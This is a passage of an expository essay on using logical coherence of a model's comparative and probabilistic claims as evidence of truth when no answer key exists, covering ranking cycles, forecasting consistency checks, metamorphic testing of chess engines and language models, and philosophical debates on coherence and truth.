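# Logical Coherence of Comparative Claims as Evidence of Truth When No Answer Key Exists

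## Checking a model's claims against each other

Consistency checking tests a model's answers when nobody has the correct answers to score them against. The examiner asks several related questions and looks for replies that cannot all be true. Suppose a hospital uses a language model to compare emergency patients two at a time and decide which one a doctor should see first. The model ranks patient A as more urgent than B, B as more urgent than C, and C as more urgent than A. No order of treatment fits all three answers, so the hospital can tell, without examining the patients, that at least one answer is false if the patients have a true order of urgency.

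In *Can LLMs Rank?*, Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026) had three small language models compare pairs of emergency patients and pairs of St. Louis households that needed housing, then counted the cycles, in which a model ranks A above B, B above C, and C above A. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), which introduces a collection of human judgements on long answers to questions, reports how often three models from 2024 and 2025 produced cycles when judging such answers: 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5.

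### Why the answer key may be missing

Ground truth means the correct answers that an examiner would use, if they were known, to score a model's claims. Emergency medicine has something close to it in the triage nurse's rating on the five-level Emergency Severity Index, which is included in the hospital records that Pokharel and colleagues used. But the rating is itself a judgement, and with hundreds of patients on five levels, many pairs of patients have the same rating. For other questions, the examiner has even less to check the claims against.

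Nobody can score a forecast about 2028 before then, but some users must act on it now. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, built a set of 3,000 consistency checks for such forecasts because a check gives a result as soon as the forecaster has answered.

In other cases the model is better at the task than its examiners. Chess is the standard example, and Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) chose it for that reason in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*. Anyone can see whether the chess program Leela Chess Zero wins its games, but no human player judges positions well enough to correct its estimate of the winning chances in a particular position.

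Mathematics has recently moved somewhat in the same direction, though what it lacks is examiners' time. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced a broad release of new results from an internal model: 722 manuscripts with full or partial solutions to 372 open problems. Four days later, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) reported in *On mass-produced math* that 42% came with a complete certificate in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. The others need human readers, who do find errors. By then OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs, and 14 others had needed repairs. DeMillo and Lipton (2026), in *The Industrialization of Noise*, call the release industrial pollution. One can reject that verdict and still accept their premise that the supply of human attention for checking proofs is finite. Leech and colleagues also mention a list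 of the "top 500" open problems in mathematics, ranked by AI systems. Lean cannot check whether one problem deserves a higher place on such a list than another.

Experts can also disagree. Appeal courts exist because judges reach different decisions on the same case. Fluri and colleagues also point out that if a court jails a suspect because it expects a new crime, nobody will find out whether the suspect would have committed one.

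Consistency checks depend on there being a correct answer, even if nobody knows it, and in most of these cases there is one. A chess position, for example, has a correct evaluation even if no human can supply it. With contested judgements it is less clear that one correct answer exists, which is why the hospital's conclusion above was conditional. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) shows what can happen without one. Its data include the choices of the model gpt-oss-20b in the Moral Machine, a set of dilemmas about whose life to spare. The choices broke the rules of a single ranking more often than random noise around one ranking would explain, and the paper proposes that they reflect several rankings. Several rankings can produce a circle of preferences without any false statement, whereas a circle of claims about which patient will die first without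 treatment must contain at least one false claim.

### Coherence is not self-agreement

A relational claim relates two or more things, as in "A is more likely than B" or "text A is clearer than text B." Such claims are convenient to check against each other because the same item appears in several of them, and the truth of some limits which others can be true. A set of claims is coherent if it breaks none of the rules that the true answers must obey together, and a set that breaks one is a violation. A consistency check asks related questions and looks for violations.

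The questions have to overlap in the right way, and in common procedures they often don't. *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (2025) describes two kinds of tournament in which a model compares candidate proofs in pairs to find the best one. With eight proofs, a knockout tournament takes seven comparisons. It never compares any three proofs in all three pairings, so it cannot produce a circle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. The absence of circles is therefore no evidence that the model is consistent. Comparing every pair takes 28 comparisons and tests 56 different groups of three.

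Much of the literature uses "consistency" for both coherence and self-agreement (giving the same answer when asked the same question again). The two are easy to confuse because an erratic judge tends to lack both, but Pokharel and colleagues show with two artificial judges that either can occur without the other.

One judge shuffles the items at random before each round of questions and answers every comparison according to that order. Its answers within a round are perfectly coherent because they all come from one list. But each new shuffle has an even chance of reversing any given comparison, so its answers agree from one round to the next no more often than coin flips would.

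Suppose a judge answers from a fixed table that ranks A over B, B over C and C over A. It will agree with itself perfectly each time a question is repeated, but its three answers cannot all be true.

Real models fall between these extremes, and the most stable model is not always the most coherent. Among the three models that Pokharel and colleagues tested, the Llama model had the best coherence on all four sets of cases, while the Qwen model produced the most stable rankings on all four but had the worst coherence on three. All three models were very small by current standards, with seven to eight billion parameters. Stability was measured by comparing two whole rankings, each built from a different random sample of the pairs, so it reflects how many comparisons went into a ranking as well as how steady the answers were.

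Fluri and colleagues gave two 2023 OpenAI models, GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4, forecasting questions in several wordings with the same meaning. They counted a strong violation when a model's probabilities for the same question differed by more than 0.2. To check whether the models were just noisy, they also asked the identical question four times. Noise of that sort accounted for less than 20% of the strong violations, so repeating questions alone would have missed most of the contradictions.

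### The rules of an ordering

A strict ordering puts items in a line with no ties. Write A > B for "A exceeds B" on whatever scale is in question, such as urgency or likelihood. Two rules do nearly all the work:

- Asymmetry: if A > B, then it is false that B > A.
- Transitivity: if A > B and B > C, then A > C.

A model's comparisons are inconsistent if they form a circle, such as A > B, B > C and C > A. The first two claims imply A > C by transitivity, and asymmetry then rules out C > A. Any two of the three claims are compatible, so an examiner who checks them two at a time will find nothing wrong. Counting such circles in a large set of comparisons requires some combinatorics.

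Language models can break even a rule as simple as asymmetry. Some tend to favour whichever item comes first in the question, so they answer A to "A or B?" and B to "B or A?". *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) therefore puts every pair to the model in both orders. It scores disagreements on single pairs separately from contradictions across a whole set of answers. It also allows ties, which strict orderings exclude. This is sensible where two texts may be equally good, although a model can then avoid many contradictions by declaring ties.

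Both rules assume a single scale. If "more urgent" means greater pain in one comparison and greater danger of death in the next, the answers can form a circle even though each is true in its own sense. In a good check, the questioner defines the comparison before asking the model anything.

### The rules of probability

Many models answer with numbers instead of comparisons. Numbers have an advantage and a catch. If a model gives rain a probability of 0.7, hail 0.2 and snow 0.1, the comparisons that follow from those numbers cannot form a circle, because the numbers themselves stand in order. Probabilities obey further rules, though, and a set of estimates can break those. Writing P(A) for the probability of event A, the basic ones are:

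- Complements sum to one: P(A) + P(not A) = 1.
- An event is no likelier than anything it implies: if A cannot happen without B, then P(A) ≤ P(B).

Fluri and colleagues illustrate the rule for complements with two questions about the United States Senate in 2035, whether more than half its members will be women and whether half or fewer will be. Exactly one answer will be yes, so the probabilities of yes must add up to one. They illustrate the rule about implication with the football World Cup, which a team cannot win without surviving the group stage. A model that gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning must therefore give it at least a 50% chance of surviving the group stage. If it gives a lower chance, at least one of the two forecasts is wrong, and we can tell this without knowing anything about Argentina's team.

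Applying the two rules together reveals contradictions that neither covers directly. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a forecaster that assigns the Democrats and the Republicans each a 60% chance of winning the 2024 presidential election. If the Democrats win, the Republicans do not. The rule for complements puts the chance that the Republicans do not win at 40%. The rule about implication then limits the Democrats' chance to at most 40%, but the forecaster assigned 60%.

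Rules can also come from the subject matter. The world record for the men's 100 metres cannot get slower, so a forecast of the record for 2040 must not exceed the forecast for 2030. A chess position without pawns, in which neither side can castle, has the same value after a quarter turn of the board. Such rules are as valid as the logical ones as long as the true answers are certain to obey them.

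### Scoring forecasts once the outcome is known

Researchers can study whether coherent forecasters are also accurate only on questions whose answers eventually become known. The usual measure of accuracy for probabilities is the Brier score, which is the mean squared difference between the forecast probabilities and the outcomes, with an outcome coded as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. For example, if a forecaster gives three events probabilities of 0.8, 0.3 and 0.6, and only the first happens, the differences are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.6. Their squares are 0.04, 0.09 and 0.36, which average to a score of about 0.16. A forecaster that always answers 0.5 scores 0.25 whatever happens, and Paleka and colleagues use that score as the benchmark for random guessing.

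Unlike the Brier score, a consistency check doesn't need outcomes, and the two can disagree. Suppose one forecaster puts the chance of rain tomorrow at 0.1 and the chance of no rain at 0.9, while a second gives 0.9 and 0.2. It rains. The first forecaster was coherent, since the two probabilities sum to 1, but has an average Brier score of 0.81 over the two questions, which is very poor. The second was incoherent, with probabilities that sum to 1.1, but scores a much better 0.025. One day proves little about either forecaster, but the example shows that coherence and accuracy are separate quantities, and any link between them needs argument or evidence.

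### Coherence as evidence of truth

Philosophers have long discussed a much stronger link between coherence and truth. Under the coherence theory, as described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Coherence Theory of Truth*, a claim's truth consists entirely in how it fits with a certain body of other claims, usually ones that people believe or would believe. Under its main rival, the correspondence theory, objective features of the world make a proposition true.

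The best-known objection to the coherence theory of truth is still Bertrand Russell's, from 1907. "Jane Austen was hanged for murder" is false, yet it coheres with some set of propositions. Defenders of the theory answer that nobody believes that set, and that truth requires coherence with what people believe.

Checking a model's claims against each other assumes only that coherence is evidence of truth, not that truth consists in coherence. Brand Blanshard argued in 1939 that anyone who accepts the weaker thesis must also accept the stronger one. If truth were correspondence to facts, he reasoned, nothing would guarantee that a perfectly coherent set of beliefs matched the facts, so coherence could not be a test of truth. Since it is a test of truth, he concluded, truth must be coherence. Nicholas Rescher's reply, that this argument works only if the test is infallible, seems right. A good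 but fallible test should be expected to give a wrong result now and then.

Most modern philosophers who give coherence a central role use it to explain justified belief and explain truth as correspondence, according to Erik Olsson's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. They also tend to require more for coherence than consistency. In one of Olsson's examples, John was at the scene of a robbery, owns the type of gun the robber used, and deposited a large sum in his bank account the next day. Each of these claims makes the others more probable. The claims in a coherent ranking of three patients support each other less. If A is more urgent than B, and B is more urgent than C, it follows that A is more urgent than C, but neither of the first two comparisons follows from the other two.

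The weaker thesis leaves two questions open. The first is what an examiner learns about the answers and the model when the model's answers contradict each other. The second is how much a thorough check that finds no contradiction should raise confidence in the answers, given that three patients can be put in six orders, all coherent but only one correct.

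## What a contradiction proves

A contradiction proves that at least one of the answers in it is wrong, provided that the correct answers obey the rule that the model's answers broke. Fluri and colleagues state this in a form that fits any task. Let f be the model and x₁, x₂, … its inputs, such as questions or chess positions. The examiner picks a relation P between inputs and a relation Q between answers such that, whenever P holds between the inputs, Q must hold between the correct answers. A consistent model then satisfies, for all inputs,

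P(x₁, x₂, …) ⟹ Q(f(x₁), f(x₂), …)

In the World Cup example, P holds between two events if the first cannot happen without the second, and Q holds between two probabilities if the first is no higher than the second. If the inputs satisfy P but the model's outputs break Q, at least one output is wrong, because the correct answers satisfy Q. The examiner only needs to be able to check P and Q.

One counterexample shows that a model is inconsistent, but to show that it is consistent, an examiner would have to rule out counterexamples across all its possible inputs, which is hard for most rules.

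### Which answer is wrong, and by how much

If a true order exists, a circle of three comparisons (A > B, B > C, C > A) proves that the set contains at least one false answer, but any of the three could be false. At most two are false, because reversing all three gives another circle.

A contradiction between numerical answers proves slightly more. Suppose a model gives the same event a probability of 0.5 in one wording and 0.7 in another. Whatever the right probability is, the two errors must add up to at least 0.2, so at least one answer is off by 0.1 or more. But the gap between the answers doesn't limit how large the errors can be. If the right probability is 0.05, both answers are far too high.

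In practice, a contradiction can be weak evidence against any particular answer. In *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025) ran about 560,000 consistency checks on GPT-4 and two other language models. In a typical check, they altered a text, for example by paraphrasing it, and had the model do the same task on both versions. They had correct answers for the original texts, and on average about 37% of the models' answers to these were wrong. Among the checks that found an inconsistency, the share was only about 48%. In the rest of those checks, the model had answered the original correctly, so any error was in its answer to the altered text.

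A violation doesn't identify the cause either. In ordinary software, an engineer can trace a failed test to a place in the code. With a language model, the cause may lie somewhere in billions of parameters, as Terragni (2026) points out in *From Untestable to Testable*.

### Sound and complete checks

Software engineers lacked answer keys long before language models existed. In *Metamorphic Testing*, Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998) consider a program that finds the shortest route between two points in a large network. Nobody can easily check that no shorter route exists, so they proposed running the program again on related inputs. If every link works in both directions, the shortest distance from y to x must equal the shortest distance from x to y. A tester can also pick any stop on the returned route and check that the program's distances to that stop and onward from it add up to the total.

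Chen and colleagues named the approach metamorphic testing, and the consistency checks in this field are a version of it. Terragni reports that Meta, NASA and Google have used it. The route example also shows that whether a rule holds can depend on the setting. In a network with one-way links, the way back may be longer than the way out, so the first rule fails, but the second still holds.

A check is sound if every violation it finds is a real error, and complete if it finds every error. Fluri and colleagues favoured soundness, relying mainly on rules that hold without exception and accepting that they would miss some errors. Cho and colleagues had an answer key, which makes it possible to estimate how many errors a check misses. Roughly three-quarters of the wrong answers to original texts produced no violation. They attribute this to the model often making a similar mistake on the altered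 version when it gets the original wrong.

### Chess

Fluri and colleagues tested Leela Chess Zero on 400,000 middle-game positions from master-level games and on 200,000 random positions without pawns. Leela rates a position on a scale from −1 (a loss for the player to move) through 0 (a draw) to 1 (a win). They used four rules:

- Board transformations: rotating or reflecting a position without pawns or castling should not change its evaluation.
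- Recommended moves: playing the move that Leela considers best should barely change the evaluation.
- Forced moves: if a player has only one legal move, playing it should not change the evaluation.
- Position mirroring: if White and Black swap positions, the evaluation for the player to move should stay the same.

The table gives the share of positions for which two evaluations that should have matched differed by more than each threshold.

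| Rule | Positions | > 0.05 | > 0.1 | > 0.25 | > 0.5 | > 0.75 | > 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board transformations | 200,000 | 20.2% | 6.1% | 0.6% | 0.09% | 0.02% | <0.01% |
| Recommended moves | 400,000 | 19.5% | 2.6% | 0.2% | 0.03% | 0.01% | <0.01% |
| Forced moves | 400,000 | 6.3% | 0.4% | 0.05% | 0.01% | <0.01% | <0.01% |
| Position mirroring | 400,000 | 0.4% | 0.07% | 0.01% | <0.01% | 0% | 0% |

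Not every entry in the table proves an error. The rule about recommended moves is only approximate, because uncertainty shrinks as a game goes on. With N half-moves left, even a good evaluation can shift by about 1/N. With 20 half-moves left, that is 0.05, the lowest threshold in the table. This does not explain the large differences. In one position from a master-level game, Leela recommended a rook move for Black, but after the move was played, its estimate of Black's chance of winning fell from 68% to 0%. The move was a blunder that gave White an opportunity to mate.

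Stockfish, another superhuman engine, also broke all four rules. Martin, Khelladi and colleagues (2025) argue in *Re-evaluating Metamorphic Testing of Chess Engines* that this doesn't make Stockfish faulty. They repeated an earlier study that had found many contradictions between Stockfish's evaluations of equivalent positions, then looked for the cause in the source code. Stockfish considers legal moves in an arbitrary order. Rotating or mirroring the board changes that order, which affects which lines of play the engine stops exploring early. When they forced the same order on both versions of a position, about 95% of the differences on random positions disappeared at a search depth of 10 half-moves. At a depth of 20, only about 10% disappeared completely, so move order explains the differences much better in shallow searches than in deep ones.

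Martin and colleagues call the behaviour a feature and not a bug, since fixing the order would slow the engine down without making it play noticeably better. That is a reasonable argument for leaving the code alone, but if two equivalent positions get different evaluations, at least one evaluation is still wrong. Their proposed patch also shows that a programmer can remove a contradiction without making the engine more accurate.

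General-purpose language models have done far worse on such tests. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Hu, Cao and colleagues (2025) asked six models from late 2025, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, to evaluate 500 positions without pawns, and then the same positions with the board rotated 180 degrees. Only one model used extended reasoning. Even the best model's two evaluations were within 300 centipawns (about three pawns) of each other for only 10.6% of the pairs. In 818 answers, a model rejected a rotated position for having more than one king on one side, although every position had one king of each colour. Those models misread the board notation, so the contradictions are little evidence of how well they judge positions they have read correctly.

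### Forecasts and bail decisions

In their second experiment, Fluri and colleagues gave GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 sets of related forecasting questions. They scored each violation from 0 to 1 and again used 0.2 as the threshold for a strong violation. They tested the rules for complements and paraphrases, along with two others. The third rule was that forecasts for successive years must move in only one direction if the quantity can only move that way, as a sports record does. The fourth was Bayes' rule, P(A | B) × P(B) = P(B | A) × P(A), where P(A | B) is the probability of A given that B happens. Both sides equal the probability that A and B both happen.

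| Rule | Sets of questions | Strong violations, GPT-3.5-turbo | Strong violations, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complements sum to one | 175 | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Paraphrases get the same answer | 104 | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Forecasts move in one direction over time | 50 | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| Bayes' rule | 51 | 68.6% | 58.8% |

The scores for Bayes' rule and complements are calculated differently, so they don't show that GPT-4 was five times worse at Bayes' rule. For complements, the score is the gap between the sum of the two probabilities and 1. For Bayes' rule, it is the square root of the gap between the two products, so any gap above 0.04 counts as strong. Suppose a model gives A and B a probability of 0.5 each, puts P(A | B) at 0.8 and puts P(B | A) at 0.7. The products are 0.40 and 0.35, so the score is 0.22, a strong violation, although changing one answer by 0.1 would repair it. Later work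 puts different rules on a common scale through arbitrage, the profit that a bettor could guarantee from the contradiction. Comparing the two models on the same rule is safer. GPT-4 did much better than GPT-3.5-turbo on the first three rules and showed no clear improvement on Bayes' rule.

Some of the contradictions had little to do with forecasting. Many of GPT-3.5-turbo's largest violations of the complement rule arose because it overlooked the word "not" or gave the probability of the opposite event. Its probability for the event itself may have been sensible.

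Fluri and colleagues also instructed GPT-4 to consider the opposite question before answering. Strong violations of the complement rule fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, but violations rose from 12.5% to 17.3% for paraphrases and from 58.8% to 68.6% for Bayes' rule. Each increase comes from only about five sets of questions, too few to show that the instruction did harm. Still, there is no sign that reducing one kind of contradiction reduced the others.

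In the third experiment, GPT-3.5-turbo decided whether to grant bail to 1,560 suspects, using data on real cases. For each suspect, the experimenters made up ten variants, five with a slightly worse criminal record and five with a slightly better one. For 78 suspects (5%), a worse record led to a better decision. The model could also answer that it was undecided, and only ten of the 78 cases were reversals between yes and no.

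Fluri and colleagues chose the question in this experiment with some care about soundness. Earlier researchers had asked whether a suspect would commit another crime within two years. Fluri and colleagues asked about bail instead, because they could not rule out that, past some number of crimes, one more makes a further offence less likely. But they were confident that committing more crimes should never help a suspect get bail.

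### Finding contradictions in stronger models

Contradictions become rarer as models improve, so random checks find fewer of them. Leela plays better when it searches more positions before answering. Searching eight times as many positions, 3,200 instead of 400, cut recommended-move violations by a factor of only 3 to 6.6, depending on the threshold. About 800 of the 400,000 tested positions showed a difference above 0.25 with the smaller search, and about 120 still did with the larger one.

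Martin and colleagues found that searching deeper eventually removed the contradictions in Stockfish's evaluations of 200 realistic positions. But in the earlier study, searching 15 or 20 half-moves deep instead of 10 brought no general improvement across the full mix of random positions, endgames and mating puzzles.

If one position in 10,000 exposes a contradiction, an examiner who picks positions at random needs 10,000 checks on average to find one. Directed search, often called adversarial search, uses the results of earlier checks to choose the next ones. Fluri and colleagues used a genetic algorithm for this. It starts with 1,000 random boards and selects those whose evaluation changes most when the board is rotated 180 degrees. It then swaps pieces between the selected boards, alters them slightly and repeats the process for up to 20 generations. They compared it with random search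 on 50,000 boards each, with Leela set to search 1,600 positions. Differences above 0.75 turned up on 0.01% of the random boards and 0.09% of the genetic algorithm's boards, or about 45 boards. Because the genetic algorithm selected for large differences, it found fewer differences above 0.05 than random search did, on 8.9% of boards against 15.0%.

Access to a model's internal workings can help much more. The same researchers tested a model that predicts whether a case before the European Court of Human Rights involves a violation of rights. Paraphrasing one randomly chosen fact of a case rarely changed the prediction, but paraphrasing the fact the model weighted most heavily flipped it in half of the cases where the model had originally predicted no violation.

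A contradiction found by directed search proves an error just as well as one found in a random sample. But the examiner still needs a random sample to estimate how often the model contradicts itself in ordinary use, because the rate at which directed search finds contradictions doesn't measure that.

### When the truth does not obey the rule

All of this assumes that the correct answers obey the rule. If they don't, a model can break the rule by answering correctly.

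A common mistake is to change a question's meaning when trying to change only its wording. Cho and colleagues examined 967 violations by hand and judged that 62% were real errors. Faulty changes to the text were the most common source of false alarms. For example, software that introduced spelling mistakes turned "the capital of Chile" into "the apitpul of Chile", and a different answer to that question is weak evidence of an error by the model. Other false alarms came from questions with several right answers, such as "son" and "successor" for the relation between Charles I and Charles II. *LLMORPH* (2026), which describes the testing software, reports that the share of false alarms ranged from 0% to 70%, depending on the rule and the task.

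Repeating a check doesn't reveal which alarms are false. When Cho and colleagues repeated failed checks until each had ten results, the check failed every time for 21% of the real errors and 23% of the false alarms. This makes sense, since a model that correctly gives different answers to two different questions will keep doing so.

Fluri and colleagues reviewed their paraphrases by hand, but one of their published examples may not be a true paraphrase. Three versions of a question ask whether armed conflict between the United States and China will kill at least 100 people before 2050. The fourth asks about at least 100 "casualties", a word that often includes the wounded. If it does here, a forecaster should give the fourth version a higher probability. Under either meaning, at least 100 casualties cannot be less likely than at least 100 deaths, so a weaker rule still holds.

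Language models can also write the rules, and those need checking too. *Investigating Metamorphic Fuzz Oracle Enhancement via Large Language Models* (2026) describes a generated rule for a program that reads YAML, a data file format. The rule was that adding spaces at the end of a file should not change its content. This rule was false, because spaces at the end of some YAML text blocks are part of the content, so the program's correct behavior looked like a bug.

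As models get better, false rules cause a larger share of the alarms. Suppose that 1% of an examiner's checks rest on a false rule and always raise an alarm. If the model really contradicts itself in 10% of the other checks, about 91% of all alarms are real. If a better model contradicts itself in only 0.1% of those checks, about 9% are real. Fluri and colleagues expect that examiners of stronger models may have to accept less reliable rules to find anything at all, and then have people or trustworthy models vet the results. In this example, vetting would be most of the work, because about 91% of the better model's alarms are false.

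Another problem is that some forecasts change what they predict. For example, a bank may be safe as long as its customers stay calm. If a trusted model publishes a 2% chance of collapse, the customers stay calm and the forecast is accurate. If it publishes 90%, they rush to withdraw their money and that forecast is accurate too. The two forecasts contradict each other, but either would be accurate if published. A forecast that remains accurate after it is published is called a fixed point, and Fluri and colleagues acknowledge that their checks do not account for cases with more than one.

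Transitivity deserves particular care, because a circle of comparisons contains an error only if the relation is transitive, and many relations are not. Rock beats scissors, scissors beats paper, and paper beats rock. *Intransitivity in Theory and in the Real World* (2015) describes dice that behave in the same way. Take three dice, each with three numbers that appear on two faces:

- Die A: 2, 4, 9
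- Die B: 1, 6, 8
- Die C: 3, 5, 7

Rolling A against B gives nine equally likely pairs of numbers. A's 2 and 4 each beat only B's 1, while A's 9 beats all three of B's numbers, so A wins five times out of nine. By the same count, B beats C and C beats A, each five times out of nine. A model that says A tends to beat B, B tends to beat C and C tends to beat A is therefore correct.

*Intransitive Machines* (2018) notes that chess players can form such circles too: A may tend to beat B, B to beat C, and C to beat A. Poddiakov (2022), in *Intransitively Winning Chess Players' Positions*, finds circles even among the positions of the players' pieces. White's first position is preferable to Black's first, Black's first to White's second, White's second to Black's second, and Black's second to White's first. Examiners can often avoid the difficulty by asking about a quantity. If they ask who has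 the higher rating instead of who would win, the correct answers cannot form a circle, because ratings are numbers. Similarly, all three dice have an average roll of 5, so a model asked which die has the highest average should call it a tie.

The philosophers Larry Temkin and Stuart Rachels deny that even "better than" is transitive. They argue that if someone repeatedly exchanges a pain for a slightly milder but much longer one, each exchange can make things worse, yet the last pain can still be better than the first. Critics such as John Broome reply that transitivity is part of what comparatives like "better than" mean. If so, a circle of such judgements must contain a mistake.

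## What the absence of contradiction proves

There are 3,628,800 ways to rank ten patients by urgency without contradiction, and only one is right. Consistency therefore cannot prove that a model's ranking is true, but it can make the ranking more probable. How much more probable depends on how the model arrived at its answers, which consistency checks do not measure.

### The isolation objection

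Coherentists hold that a belief is justified by its coherence with other beliefs. The oldest objection to this view, the isolation objection, is that coherence is a relation among beliefs, so a system of beliefs could be highly coherent and have no contact with the world. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy pairs this with the alternative systems objection, that a coherent system has rivals that are just as coherent and contradict it. The ten patients' other rankings are rivals of this kind. Olsson (2002), in *What Is the Problem of Coherence and Truth?*, remarks that a well-composed novel may be far more coherent than reality.

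Laurence BonJour tried to meet the objection in *The Structure of Empirical Knowledge* (1985). He required a justified system of beliefs to leave room for observation. Some of its beliefs must arise spontaneously, as perceptions do, and the system must include the belief that many kinds of these are reliable. Hauptli (2013) sets out the rest of the argument in *Lectures on Bonjour’s The Structure of Empirical Knowledge Chapter 8*. New observations keep arriving, and any of them could upset the system. BonJour thought that if it stayed coherent and stable for a long time anyway, the best explanation was that it roughly matched the world.

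Hauptli objects that the argument needs real observations, while BonJour's requirement guarantees only apparent ones. Susan Haack had made the same objection, and in *Haack on Justification and Experience* (1997) BonJour concedes that a coherent system can appear to receive input from the world without receiving any. He also concedes that rival systems are then possible again, each with its own supposed observations. A model could likewise add to its ranking the claim that it had read the patients' records, and this claim would fit the ranking whether or not it was true.

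An examiner is better placed than a coherentist because they can sometimes check a model's answers against the world. Even a few such checks provide the input that BonJour could not guarantee. The remaining question is what coherence adds to these checks, which philosophers have mostly studied by considering witness testimony.

### Agreeing witnesses

C. I. Lewis described the standard case in *An Analysis of Knowledge and Valuation* (1946), where several rather unreliable witnesses independently tell the same story. None would be convincing alone, but together they can be, because there are so many false stories to tell that two false witnesses would be very unlikely to tell the same one.

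The arithmetic is simple enough to do in full. Take a question with ten possible answers, all equally likely at the outset. Each witness gives the right answer 30% of the time and spreads the errors evenly, so that each of the nine wrong answers comes up 7.8% of the time. Bayes' rule gives the probability that a single witness's answer is right:

(0.1 × 0.3) / (0.1 × 0.3 + 0.9 × 0.078) = 0.30

If a second witness independently gives the same answer, the figures for the reports are squared:

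(0.1 × 0.3²) / (0.1 × 0.3² + 0.9 × 0.078²) ≈ 0.62

A third agreeing witness raises the probability to 0.86 and a fourth to 0.96, so the answer is nearly certain even though each witness is wrong most of the time. But a few changes to the two-witness case show that this result is fragile.

| Two witnesses who give the same answer | Probability that it is right |
|---|---|
| Independent, each right 30% of the time | 0.62 |
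| Each right 30% of the time, but the second copies the first half the time | 0.34 |
| The second always copies the first | 0.30 |
| Independent, each right 15% of the time | 0.22 |
| Independent, each right 10% of the time (chance) | 0.10 |

A witness who always copies another adds no evidence, because the second report would match the first whether the first was true or false. Witnesses who are only as accurate as chance add none either. Even if a hundred of them agreed, the probability that their answer is true would still be 0.10.

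Agreement therefore counts as evidence only if each report has some credibility of its own and the reports are at least partly independent. Reports are independent in this sense if, once we take as given what actually happened, learning one doesn't change the probability of the other. Olsson calls this conditional independence. When we don't know what happened, one such report can still help us predict the next, because good witnesses often agree simply by describing the same event.

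BonJour accepted the need for independence but thought Lewis was wrong to require credibility as well. He argued that with enough agreement, truth-telling would be the only available explanation, even if nobody had any reason to trust any of the witnesses beforehand. If "independent" means conditionally independent, as it usually does, Lewis was provably right. If a report leaves the probability of a claim unchanged, the report is equally likely whether the claim is true or false. The likelihoods of conditionally independent reports multiply, so any number of such reports together are also equally likely either way.

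The philosopher Michael Huemer published an early version of this proof in 1997 and later changed his mind about what it showed. In *Does Probability Theory Refute Coherentism?* (2011), he proposes a weaker notion of independence, which requires only that a second witness be more likely to agree with the first if the claim is true than if it is false. Reports that are useless individually can then be useful together. Suppose two people each say yes half the time regardless of the facts, but always match when the claim is true and always differ when it is false. One yes is uninformative, but two yeses prove the claim, and so do two noes. Huemer avoids this unwanted result by redefining a useless witness as one whose assertion makes no difference when the other witness does not support it. The revised conditions are consistent with each other, but why real witnesses would satisfy them is still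 unexplained, and Huemer himself does not find coherentism plausible. In *Reconciling probability theory and coherentism* (2013), Duddy points out a different gap in the proof, which does not cover testimonies that agree on incidental details as well as on the claim.

The degree of coherence alone does not determine the probability of truth. In the table, two witnesses agree just as completely at 15% accuracy as at 30%, but the probability that their answer is true is 0.22 in the first case and 0.62 in the second. According to Olsson, Lewis was wrong to think that nobody needs to know how credible each report is initially, as long as each has some credibility and the reports are coherent enough.

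Agreement is also weaker evidence of truth when there are fewer possible answers, which puts relational claims at a disadvantage. If the question is which of two patients is more urgent, there is only one wrong answer, so witnesses who are wrong always agree. If two independent witnesses are each right 60% of the time and they agree, the probability that they are right is 0.95 with ten possible answers but only 0.69 with two.

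### A larger set is less likely to be wholly true

Peter Klein and Ted Warfield argued in 1994 that a more coherent set of beliefs can even be less likely to be true. Their example, which Merricks (1995) quotes in *On Behalf of the Coherentist*, is a detective with good evidence that a Mr. Dunnit committed a murder. Dunnit had a motive and several credible witnesses saw him do it, but another credible witness saw him two hundred miles away at the time. The detective then finds evidence that Dunnit has an identical twin, whom the last witness must have seen. Adding the twin makes the detective's beliefs more coherent. But the larger set is less probable than the smaller one, because a set is true only if every belief in it is true, and the belief about the twin could be false.

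Merricks accepts that adding beliefs to a set makes it less likely that all of them are true, but he rejects this as the standard for judging the set. He says we want true beliefs, which is a different goal from having a set of beliefs with no falsehood in it. The surest way to avoid any falsehood is to believe almost nothing. In the detective example, the existence of a twin explains away Dunnit's alibi, which makes Dunnit's guilt more probable without making any of the detective's earlier beliefs less probable.

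Luc Bovens and Olsson replied in 2002 that Klein and Warfield had also computed the wrong probability. The detective has each claim because somebody reported it, and the report is itself evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the dispute with an animal called Tweety. The numbers here are invented to show how much the correction matters. A zoo has 1,000 animals, of which 300 are birds. Ten of the birds are penguins and five are other flightless birds. Of the 700 other animals, 690 cannot fly. Someone picks an animal at random and names it Tweety. Jane reports that Tweety is a bird, and Carl that it cannot fly. Then Rick reports that it is a penguin. Each makes such a report 90% of the time if it is true and 10% of the time if it is false, independently of the others.

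Before anyone reports, all three claims are less likely to be true together than just Jane's and Carl's, since only ten of the animals are penguins and fifteen are flightless birds. Given Jane's and Carl's reports, there is only a 12% chance that both are right, because flightless birds are rare and one of the two has quite likely made a mistake. Adding Rick's report raises the chance that everyone is right to 44%, even though his claim could also be false.

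A consistency check needs both of the replies it compares. A model that has answered a thousand questions without contradicting itself has almost certainly got at least one wrong, because it has given so many answers. That is no reason for it to answer fewer questions. The useful quantity is the probability that each answer is correct, given that this model gave it and the others.

### Why no measure of coherence always tracks truth

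The corrected question is whether a more coherent set of reports is more likely to be true when other things are equal, in particular when the sources are equally reliable. To answer it, one first has to measure coherence. Two of the simplest proposals for a pair of claims A and B are:

- Overlap: P(A and B) / P(A or B)
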